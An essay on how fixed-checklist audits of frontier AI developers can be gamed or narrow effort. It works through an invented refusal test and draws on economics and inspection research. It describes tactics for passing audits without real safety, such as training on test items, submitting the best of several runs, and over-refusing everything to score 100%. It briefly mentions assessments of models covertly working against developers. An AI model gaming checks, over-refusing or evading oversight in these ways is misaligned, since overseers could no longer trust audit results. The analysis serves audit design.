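# Gaming and narrowing when AI systems are audited against fixed checklists

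## What a checklist audit is, and which audits AI developers face

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation or a product against a standard, usually by someone who did not do the work. Auditors have examined hospitals, schools, factories and banks for decades, often using a checklist. The auditor marks each criterion on the list as met or not met, and a grade, a licence or a fine depends on the result. Governments are now setting up audits of artificial intelligence, especially of frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

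Critics of checklists complain that scores can rise without any change in what they are meant to measure, and that effort can shift away from whatever the list omits. Whether AI audits will have either problem depends in part on whether they use checklists, and at the end of 2026 most do not, though that may change.

A fixed checklist is a list of audit criteria set before the audit begins and known in advance to the auditee (the organisation or AI system under audit). This excludes lists that the auditor keeps secret or draws up on the day. Many audits have no fixed checklist. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) writes that auditors may take the expectations they test from sources including ethical principles, standards bodies and regulations, and he describes methods ranging from statistical checks of a model's answers to interviews and ethnography.

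### One criterion, from wording to consequence

Here is a short checklist for an AI developer. All three items are invented, and so is the test set.

1. Policy: the developer has published a safety policy and revised it within the past twelve months.
2. Refusals: the model declines at least 95% of the 500 harmful requests in the test set Harm-500.
3. Incidents: the developer has reported every safety incident to the regulator within 15 days of discovering it.

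A developer that meets all three receives a certificate, and without the certificate it cannot sell the model to government agencies.

The purpose of the refusal item is that the model should not help anyone cause serious harm. Nobody can measure that directly, so whoever wrote the list chose a stand-in, the share of 500 known requests that the model refuses. The developer runs the requests, and a grading program marks each answer as a refusal or not. This already requires a decision about how to count answers that open with an apology and then give half the requested instructions. If the log shows 478 refusals, or 95.6%, the auditor enters a pass. With 474 refusals, or 94.8%, the entry would be a fail. The office that issues certificates receives the pass but not the log.

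The model passes whether the 22 requests it answered are scattered randomly through the set or are all of the set's questions about growing pathogens. The item does not cover requests in other words or other languages, harm that a user extracts in harmless-looking pieces over a long conversation, or what the model does as an agent, taking actions on a computer without a person approving each one. A model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about safe doses, scores 100%.

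The evidence for the policy item is a web page and a date. A policy that promises to "consider" risks passes as easily as one that commits the developer to halting a release, and is much easier to keep. The item doesn't test whether staff follow the policy. A real counterpart is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The law goes further than the invented item by requiring implementation, but an auditor can confirm publication in a minute, while confirming implementation might take months.

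The incident item also has a counterpart in SB 53. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Checking reports against such a deadline doesn't measure anything that happens before the reporting period begins, including how well a developer monitors its systems. A developer with good monitoring could find 40 incidents in a year, report 38 of them in time and fail, while one that barely monitors its systems finds three, reports all three promptly and passes. The item also gives no credit for working out what went wrong.

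The last step, the consequence, determines how much people care about the other steps. Several organisations that test AI models have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model and that it got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The shortfall was recorded in a disclosure form. When so little depends on meeting a criterion, people have little reason to cheat or to comply.

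A careful auditor can disclose some of what a pass mark hides. Diakopoulos describes strong audits as open about which questions the auditor asked and did not ask, which thresholds applied, and where the data or sampling fell short. This openness helps readers of the audit, but it does not enable a one-off test to catch harms that appear only over years.

### Gaming and narrowing

Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not serve the purpose the score stands for. Narrowing means moving effort from unscored work to scored work, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

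Suppose a developer's refusal score rises from 90% one year to 96% the next. The developer may have retrained the model to recognise harmful requests more reliably, in which case the model will also refuse about 96% of fresh requests of the same kind, and the improvement is real. Or it may have trained the model on the 500 requests themselves, leaving the refusal rate on fresh ones at 90%. That is gaming, even though nothing in the invented item forbids it. The other two items can also be gamed. A developer can change the date on its policy page and little else, or start the 15-day clock when a manager classifies an event as an incident instead of when an engineer first notices it.

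Narrowing is harder to see because the score can be accurate and nobody has to deceive anyone. For example, a manager might move all ten people who test how the model behaves in long conversations to testing single requests once the checklist comes out. The 96% score may hold up on any new set of requests, but the model may have become more dangerous in long conversations, which nobody now tests.

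A model can also pass by luck. Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same request may get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Suppose a model has a 94% chance of refusing each request in the set, just short of the 95% pass mark, and each answer is an independent draw. Over 500 requests, the score has a standard deviation of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the model reaches 95% or better in roughly one run out of five. Such a pass is measurement error if the developer runs the test once. Running the test three times and submitting only the best log is gaming, and it raises the chance of a pass to about one half (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

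Each of these explanations needs a different check. Repeating the test and counting every run reveals luck. A held-out test, which measures the same quality with questions the auditee has not seen, reveals training on the published questions. Neither check reveals narrowing. Detecting it requires measuring the work that the checklist leaves out, ideally both before the checklist is introduced and afterwards, and auditors seldom have a reason to do this.

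Gaming is easy to confuse with a test that was poor from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening the scope from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems acting together, adds more sources of variation at each step. Gaming and narrowing are responses to a test, and they can spoil even a well-designed one.

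The line between gaming and improvement is not always sharp. A developer that trains on thousands of requests resembling the 500 will probably improve more on those 500 than on other requests, but some of the improvement on other requests will be genuine. How much carries over has to be measured.

### Where AI audits stand in December 2026

Evidence about checklists comes from organizations that knew the criteria beforehand and could prepare for them. It applies most directly to AI audits whose criteria are already fixed, and less to audits where the auditor chooses the tests, because the developer has less to prepare for. Where nobody has written the criteria yet, the evidence is useful only as advice to the people drafting them.

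| Regime | Duty to undergo an audit | Criteria in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Unclear; probably the developer's own published framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | Left to the auditor |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Continuing, if legislators agree | Not yet written |
| EU AI Act | When the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | Duties fixed in broad terms; tests left to the evaluator |
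| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Not yet written; the companies are to write them |

Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers every year from 2028. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandated outside evaluations, which is true only of duties already in force. It is less clear what criteria the Illinois auditors will use, though the obvious candidate is the safety framework that each developer publishes. If so, the developer would be writing its own checklist, would know everything on it and could weaken any requirement that proved inconvenient. Evidence about fixed checklists would then apply fully, but it would apply much less if the auditors used their own methods.

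California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to be audited. Legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030 as part of SB 53, but they removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to the Assembly's analysis. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", using criteria that the agency must develop by 1 January 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers do not have to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. It also sets no fixed tests, so auditors applying for designation propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

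The published criteria under SB 813 require the auditor to have enough technical expertise, manage its conflicts of interest and refuse any fee that depends on the result. Because the criteria apply to auditors, any gaming of a fixed checklist under this law will start with them.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a tracker with successive digests of the bill, shows how much legislators changed it. In an early version, private bodies would have certified models, and a certificate would have given the developer a presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care. A later version had a state commission write standards for the assessments. A second California State Assembly analysis describes two tiers, "minimum compliance" and "advanced safety". That would have been a fixed checklist, or close to one. The final law drops both the state-written standards and the legal presumption, and a court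 may treat an audit as relevant to a claim of harm but not as conclusive. Developers therefore have less reason to prepare specifically for the audit, since it has fewer set requirements and passing it gives them less legal protection.

Developers may soon become familiar with the auditors' methods, though. Each designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methodologies, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. A developer that hires the same auditor three years in a row will have a fair idea of what to expect.

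Newsom also convened four experts in September. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, their brief included whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate audit and whether to require evaluators who work inside the companies. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency wrote in consultation with the four experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services.

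Its answer on adequacy mostly concerns who audits, how often and with what access. The Governor of California explains in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and that independent testing would run through training, development and deployment. UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the agency also wants California to consider having officials assign auditors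 to companies, which now hire their own. The agency also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and a deadline is the kind of item that a checklist can score.

These proposals won't bind anyone until legislators act. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the proposals become law, the audit criteria will include both the state's standards and the auditors' more detailed test procedures. Developers will know the standards in advance, so evidence about fixed checklists will apply to them. That evidence will apply to the test procedures only to the extent that auditors publish them or reuse them unchanged.

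The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents, and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, but its signatories write their own safety frameworks and set their own risk thresholds. The EU recommends that large developers hire outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR. A developer knows its duties under the Act but not which tests the Commission's evaluators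 would run. Findings about checklists apply fairly well to the paperwork and incident reports, but only weakly to the Commission's model evaluations. In this respect the model evaluations differ from older schemes with longer records, such as New York City's audits of hiring software and the EU's own audits of large online platforms.

The main federal arrangement in the United States is an accord signed by President Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with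 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and is to aim for an independent board committee to have met and reviewed compliance. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would write testing requirements into law.

The order of those dates is odd, because an auditor may sign its contract a month before the client has settled the standards for the controls to be audited. The client writes those standards itself, and once they exist they could well become a fixed checklist in the full sense. The client can then leave out the items it expects to fail, which a school or a hospital can seldom do.

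OpenAI's first agreements under the accord differ considerably from a checklist. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it has signed with four outside assessors, each with a separate task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether models do as they should) and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. These are research questions without a pass mark, and OpenAI cannot train a model on them as it could on 500 known requests. But OpenAI did have a say in which questions the assessors would study.

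## The case that fixed checklists are gamed and narrow practice

Critics of fixed checklists usually start from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to lose its value once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart was explaining why the British government had failed to control inflation through targets for the money supply. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote him as writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". They attribute this to people acting differently when they know that someone will use their data to control them.

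The refusal item on the invented checklist could fail in this way. Suppose researchers try the requests in Harm-500 on twenty models whose developers have never seen them. The models that refuse more of the requests will probably also be harder to misuse in other ways, because careful training produces both. A regulator notices the pattern and makes a 95% refusal rate a condition of sale. Every developer now has a reason to raise the score in the easiest way, which is to train on the 500 requests. A careless developer can do this as easily as a careful one, so the score no longer distinguishes between them once developers are trying to raise it.

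In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell drew a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator in making social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Unlike Goodhart's law, which concerns only the number, Campbell's also covers damage to the work itself, including narrowing.

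Some of his examples are still among the best. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. In their defense, they pointed out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Managers at an employment office rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Soviet factories made the heaviest nails they could when their targets were set by weight, and the smallest when their targets were set by number.

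Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. Officials protected the vote count with many precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. If so, the pressure to distort a number can matter more than the safeguards around it. But he described his evidence as predominantly anecdotal, and neither his law nor Goodhart's specifies how large the effect will be.

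### Audits that verify paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting and former financial auditor, applied the criticism to auditing itself in *The Audit Society* (1999). He argues that the demands people make of audits do not match what audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they cover. An auditor with two weeks and no medical training cannot judge a hospital's surgery, but can check whether the hospital has a system for reviewing its surgeons, whether the committee met and whether someone signed the minutes. Hospitals therefore build systems that leave records, and the auditor ends up checking the records.

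*In checking, we trust* (1997), the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor's review of Power's book in Times Higher Education, quotes Power as writing that an organisation's efficiency and effectiveness are "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself". This goes further than Goodhart's law, which starts with a regularity that held until someone put pressure on it. In Power's account, there may have been no agreed idea of good performance before the audit, and the audit criteria become the definition.

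Power's example from his own profession is the research assessment exercise, which graded British universities' research. It gave academics a reason to teach less and write more. Editing books, organising conferences and reviewing other people's work lost their official value because nobody had devised a measure for them. According to a summary of Power's research published by the exercise's successor, the REF, "value-for-money" audits were supposed to examine outcomes and the effectiveness of policy but tended to examine measurable outputs and costs.

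An auditor of an AI developer could easily end up in the same position, confirming that the developer has a safety committee and that the committee met four times last year and approved each release. A developer could do all of this without changing anything about its models.

Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that accounting and auditing do not inherently destroy value and may add to it. Critics had pressed him to explain how the effects he described persist, and Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a model of the audit trail. His original thesis is better at describing how paperwork can displace substance than at predicting when it will.

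### What rule by targets takes for granted

Bevan and Hood studied the "star ratings" that the English Department of Health introduced in 2001, which reduced about 50 kinds of published targets to a single grade for each health care organisation. Managers of organisations with poor grades faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood argue that such a system can work as intended only if two assumptions hold, and they judged both unjustified after comparing them with hospital and ambulance data.

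The first assumption, which Bevan and Hood call synecdoche, is that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole. Whoever sets the targets has already decided that some work has priority over the rest. Only a few parts of that priority work have measures that an overseer can read like a dial. Many more have what they, borrowing from Carter and colleagues, call "tin openers", indicators that give a reason to investigate but produce false alarms and miss real failures. Some parts have no usable data at all. The number of safety incidents that an AI developer reports is a tin opener, because better monitoring raises it too.

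The other assumption is that gaming stays small. That depends on who is being measured, and Bevan and Hood distinguish four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" neither volunteer bad news nor hide it. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the overseer's goals but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they do. Targets can still work if most of those being measured are saints or honest triers and remain so, or if good measures cover enough of the priority work to leave little room for gaming.

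Honest organisations may not stay honest when they see others get better grades by gaming. Bevan and Hood compare this danger to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 60 have safe models and pass the audit, and 40 do not deserve to pass. If ten of the 40 game the checklist successfully, there are 70 passes, and 86% of them are deserved. If all 40 learn to do it, everyone passes and only 60% of the passes are deserved, which is what a buyer could have assumed without any audit. The measure has then collapsed, as Goodhart predicted, even though the 60 developers with safe models have done nothing wrong.

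Bevan and Hood take three kinds of gaming from the history of Soviet planning. *Ratchet effects* arise when overseers base next year's target on this year's result, which gives managers who expect to stay in the job a reason not to do too well. An observer of Soviet industry wrote in 1958 that a wise director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. *Threshold effects* arise when everyone faces the same cut-off. Those below it have a reason to improve and those well above it have a reason to slacken, so results crowd towards the target. *Output distortions* are gains on the target at the expense of important things that nobody measures, such as quality. Bevan and Hood count these distortions as gaming, so their term includes narrowing even without deception.

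The obvious fixes for threshold effects and the ratchet effect work against each other. Giving each organisation a target based on its own past results reduces threshold effects but strengthens the ratchet, while a single national standard does the reverse. An AI regulator would face the same choice. With a fixed pass mark of 95%, a developer whose model refuses 99% of harmful requests could let that rate fall to 95% and still pass. If each developer instead had to beat its own previous score, it would have a reason to stay below 99% in the first year so that later targets were easier to beat.

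An overseer who does not know how many auditees belong to each type cannot tell what a met target means. Take the model that refused 478 of the 500 requests and passed. Any of these situations could lie behind the result:

1. All is well, on the list and off it.
2. The model does refuse harmful requests more reliably, but the developer paid for this by neglecting something that nobody measures, such as the model's behaviour in long conversations.
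3. The score is accurate and the purpose is lost, because the developer trained the model on the 500 requests or made it refuse nearly everything.
4. The model failed, and the developer concealed this by altering the log or by stretching the definition of a refusal to include half-answers.

The regulator cannot tell from the pass mark whether to do nothing, widen the checklist, replace the test or investigate a fraud.

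Regulators may also prefer not to discover gaming. In the Soviet system, supervisors were judged on the same indicators as the factories they oversaw, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the data behind the English ratings, and suggest that a suspicious reader could see this as the government choosing not to look for evidence that might undermine its successes.

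### A model of divided effort

None of this explains why an organisation rewarded for one kind of work would do less of another, rather than carry on with the rest as before. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) addresses this question, beginning with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Economists' usual model of incentives gave a worker a single task, so it could not account for the opponents' worry. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, so that a reward affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

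A simplified version needs only two tasks. An auditee puts effort t₁ into scored work and t₂ into unscored work. It cares about both for their own sake, with a weight of 1 on each, and it also receives a reward b for every unit of scored work. Effort is costly, and increasingly so. The auditee chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this total as large as possible:

t₁ + t₂ + b·t₁ − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − g·t₁·t₂

The number g measures how doing more of one task affects the difficulty of the other. If g is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, as when the same ten people have to do both. If g is zero, neither task affects the other. If g is negative, each makes the other easier, as when a team's testing software for the scored work also speeds up the unscored work.

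The auditee increases each kind of effort until a little more of it would cost exactly as much as it brings in. For scored work, the gain from a little more is 1 + b and the cost is t₁ + g·t₂. For unscored work, the gain is 1 and the cost is t₂ + g·t₁. This gives two equations:

1 + b = t₁ + g·t₂

1 = t₂ + g·t₁

The second equation gives t₂ = 1 − g·t₁. Putting this into the first and rearranging gives the solution, which holds for g between −1 and 1 as long as t₂ does not fall below zero:

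t₁ = (1 + b − g) / (1 − g²)

t₂ = (1 − g − g·b) / (1 − g²)

| Interaction g | Reward b | Scored work t₁ | Unscored work t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0 (tasks independent) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, raising the reward from 0 to 1 triples the scored work and reduces the unscored work to zero, even though the auditee cares about both as much as before. Each extra unit of scored work displaces g units of unscored work, and g is 0.5 here. When g is zero, the reward doesn't change the unscored work, and when g is −0.5, the reward increases it. Narrowing therefore depends on the two kinds of work competing, which critics of checklists often assume.

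Narrowing is sometimes worthwhile. With g at 0.5, total effort rises from 1.33 to 2 as the reward goes up, and a regulator who valued both kinds of work equally might accept some loss of one for a larger gain in the other. Suppose a unit of scored work is worth v₁ to the public and a unit of unscored work is worth v₂. An extra unit of scored work then brings a net gain of v₁ − g·v₂. If the regulator counts the auditee's costs as well as the public's benefit, the best reward equals that gain. With g at 0.5, the best reward is 0.5 when both kinds of work are worth 1, and zero when unscored work is worth 2 instead.

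This is the critics' strongest result. The calculation doesn't assume that the measure is inaccurate or that anyone cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model includes measurement error and a risk-averse worker, and they show that the best reward for a useful activity can be zero even when it is measured with perfect reliability. They use a similar argument to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder chasing the bonus would cut back on those. In their version, a flat fee is best if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, time spent on one task comes entirely out of the other, and the job is worthless without the care that nobody can measure.

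One more term adds gaming to the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that a worker may be able to influence a measure through activities nobody wants, such as manipulating accounts. Suppose the auditee can add an amount m to its score without doing real work, at a cost of ½m², and is rewarded on the whole score, t₁ + m. It will then choose m = b, so there is no gaming without a reward. With a reward of 1 and g at 0.5, the auditee does 2 units of scored work and reports 3. A larger reward increases both real work and gaming, and the regulator sees only the sum.

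The value of g, which the algebra does not determine, depends partly on how an organisation divides its work. The manager was able to move ten people from testing long conversations to testing single requests because they belonged to one team with one budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer does better to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the other tasks to someone else, because rewarding the measured tasks then can't draw effort away from the others.

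### The warning for AI audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) raise the same concerns about frontier developers, although they want many more outside audits. One of the most urgent challenges they list for the field is to set standards high enough that auditing does not "devolve into a checkbox exercise" or lag behind changes in the industry. They also want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics and criteria, and to protect those criteria against gaming, instead of only confirming results on tests the company has picked.

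Their "abstraction error" is close to Bevan and Hood's synecdoche. An auditor makes this error by examining one component and treating the result as a verdict on the whole system or company. A refusal score for a public chatbot, for example, gives no information about a more capable model that the developer uses only internally, or about how well the company protects its models from theft.

AI also changes faster than most things auditors examine. Developers adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users find new ways to use them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A rigid standard makes this worse, because a developer could keep meeting every item on a checklist written for an earlier generation of models after the main dangers had become ones it doesn't cover.

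Several of the authors work at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably get more work from audits that need expert judgement than from audits that anyone could do by filling in a form. This is a reason for some caution about their preference for flexible audits. Their warning about checklists rests mainly on current assessment practice and the experience of other industries, since frontier developers have little experience of audits against fixed lists.

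## The case for fixed checklists

Defenders of fixed checklists can accept most of this criticism and still prefer a list to the alternative. Without one, somebody has to decide case by case what counts as safe enough. If a regulator replaced the 95% refusal item with a judgment of whether a model is "adequately resistant to misuse", one auditor might fail a model for answering a nurse's question about dangerous doses, and a year later another might fail it for refusing the same question. The developer could not have read either standard beforehand, and it would have no way to be sure of passing in the third year.

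Managers can plan for a published list. The list also sets a minimum standard, because a developer that would otherwise have ignored misuse has to reach a 95% refusal rate, and buyers can compare developers that took the same test. A developer that fails with 474 refusals, one short of passing, can ask for the log and dispute the grading of a single answer. It can't dispute an auditor's general impression in that way. Checking a list also costs much less than assessing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A fixed list also makes it harder for an auditor to favour a client, because the auditor would have to record a false result rather than interpret a vague standard generously.

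These advantages have limits even in theory. A minimum standard protects people only from the harms it lists, and an item that is easy for the auditor to check may also be easy for the developer to satisfy. The right to dispute a grade most helps companies with good lawyers. But researchers can test the main claim, that auditors left to their own judgement will be inconsistent or unfair.

### How much inspectors disagree

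Some of the best evidence comes from food inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a trial in which Ho and the county health department randomly assigned half the inspection staff to review one another's work. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored health code violations separately, then compared results. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they had seen identical conditions. In one restaurant, two inspectors saw staff make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and could not agree on whether this was a violation.

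Other inspectorates have similar problems. Ho cites a study of forty nuclear inspectors, some of whom detected fewer than 10% of violations and others more than 60%. New York City assigned its restaurant inspectors at random, but some gave an average of 15 violation points and others an average of 50, at a time when 28 points meant failure. Food inspectors also cite more violations after visiting a bad establishment, according to *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Inspectors can also use their discretion to extort money. In 1988 and 1989, 46 current and former members of New York's restaurant inspectorate, which then had a staff of 70, pleaded guilty to extortion or were convicted of it.

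These inspectors already had written rules, which is a problem for defenders of fixed checklists. The federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages, and health codes contain requirements such as "adequate spacing" between foods. The disagreements therefore show how much judgement a list still requires, and New York's inspectors extorted money while enforcing a published code. A defender can reply that vague items are to blame, and that a refrigerator's temperature leaves less to argue about than "adequate spacing". That is probably right, but the refusal item looks precise too, and two auditors could still disagree about how to score half-answers.

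As a remedy, King County had the peer reviewers meet every week to discuss the items that caused the most disagreement, and the department used their results to write guidance. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to cite 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the group also became more consistent. The additional citations don't prove that the food became safer, but the trial suggests that people apply a written standard the same way only after they have compared cases.

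### Inspections and injuries

Consistent scores are of little use if audits change only the paperwork, as Power fears they do. California's workplace inspections offer a test because the state chose some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no reduction in employment, sales or credit ratings.

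This is strong evidence because the safety rules exist to prevent injuries, and because random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected firms were safer to begin with. Underreporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the cost of injuries fell by more than the number reported. If employers had only discouraged workers from reporting injuries after an inspection, the number would have fallen by more than the cost, since minor injuries are the easiest to hide.

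However, the study compared inspected firms with uninspected ones. Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the result can't show whether an inspector with a fixed list prevents more injuries than an equally expert inspector without one. It does count against the broader suspicion that inspecting firms against known rules improves only their records.

### Publishing the results

Defenders also say that a common measure lets outsiders compare organisations, which keeps pressure on the weaker ones. In Wales, researchers had an unusual chance to see what happens when the comparison stops. From 1992 to 2001, newspapers in England and Wales ranked secondary schools using official tables of exam results. The Welsh government abolished its tables in July 2001, but pupils in both countries still took GCSEs, the exams at age 16, and inspectors still visited schools.

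In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010) compared the change in Welsh results with the change in English ones. For example, if average scores had risen by 5 points in England and 3 in Wales, the estimated effect of abolition would be −2 points. They matched Welsh schools with similar English ones and took account of how well pupils had done at 14. Abolition lowered Welsh results by an estimated 1.92 GCSE grades per pupil, or about one grade in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five grades of C or better, which newspapers used to rank schools, was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

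The losses were greatest in schools with the poorest and lowest-attaining pupils, while schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. This fits the idea of a floor, since the tables seem to have mattered most to the schools with the most reason to fear a low ranking.

Burgess and colleagues also looked for signs of gaming. A school that cared only about its ranking would concentrate on pupils close to a fifth C, and this would raise the ranked figure more than the average grade, which newspapers did not use for ranking. The two measures changed by almost the same amount, 0.24 and 0.23 of a standard deviation between schools. Gaming of the ranked figure therefore can't explain much of the result.

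But both measures come from the same exams, so a school that drilled every pupil for GCSEs and cut back on everything else would improve on both. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that ending publication may have shifted teaching towards broader educational outcomes, and we can't tell from exam grades whether it did. The size of the effect is also uncertain. It peaked at 3.88 grades in 2006 and fell to 2.03 by 2008. England introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005 and Wales in 2007, which may have exaggerated the effect in the years between, though Burgess and colleagues think these qualifications made up too small a share of pupils' scores to matter much. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* credits the finding with contributing to the reversal of the Welsh policy in 2011.

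Publishing ratings did less for restaurants. King County began displaying ratings at restaurants after a public petition, and phased them in so that researchers could measure the effect. A separate team of contractors observed food handling without reporting to the owners. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or risky practices after eighteen months. Inspectors cited fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness, but the contractors saw no matching improvement in kitchens. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors more lenient.

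Publishing a score can put pressure on the auditor as well as the organization being audited. An inspector has to give a restaurant owner a bad rating in person, while the examiner who marks a GCSE paper never meets the head teacher. This may be one reason publishing scores appeared to work better in schools than in restaurants.

### Bevan against Gubb

In January 2009 the British Medical Journal published a debate on whether targets had done more harm than good in the English National Health Service. Gwyn Bevan defended them, although he and Hood had documented how hospitals and ambulance services gamed the targets. James Gubb, who ran the health unit at the think tank Civitas, argued against them.

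Gubb (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, rejected the idea that health workers need "buttons pressed and levers pulled" to perform well. He thought the hardest problems in health care were failures of communication, leadership, teamwork and integration, and that targets had made them worse. He argued that people start to act like knaves and pawns when managers treat them that way. He preferred the methods Taiichi Ohno developed at Toyota, which redesign the whole system of work, and named Flinders Medical Centre in Australia as one of the first hospitals to adopt them.

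Bevan compares the targets with the system they replaced. According to LSE's account of his research, *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, the earlier system rewarded failing hospitals with extra money. England then introduced the star ratings, which carried sanctions for managers, while Wales did not. By 2002, waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales. Bevan concluded that targets with sanctions can work where they accurately measure an important part of performance and are hard to manipulate. Where a target is only a proxy, as in policing, the pressure to meet it can make performance worse.

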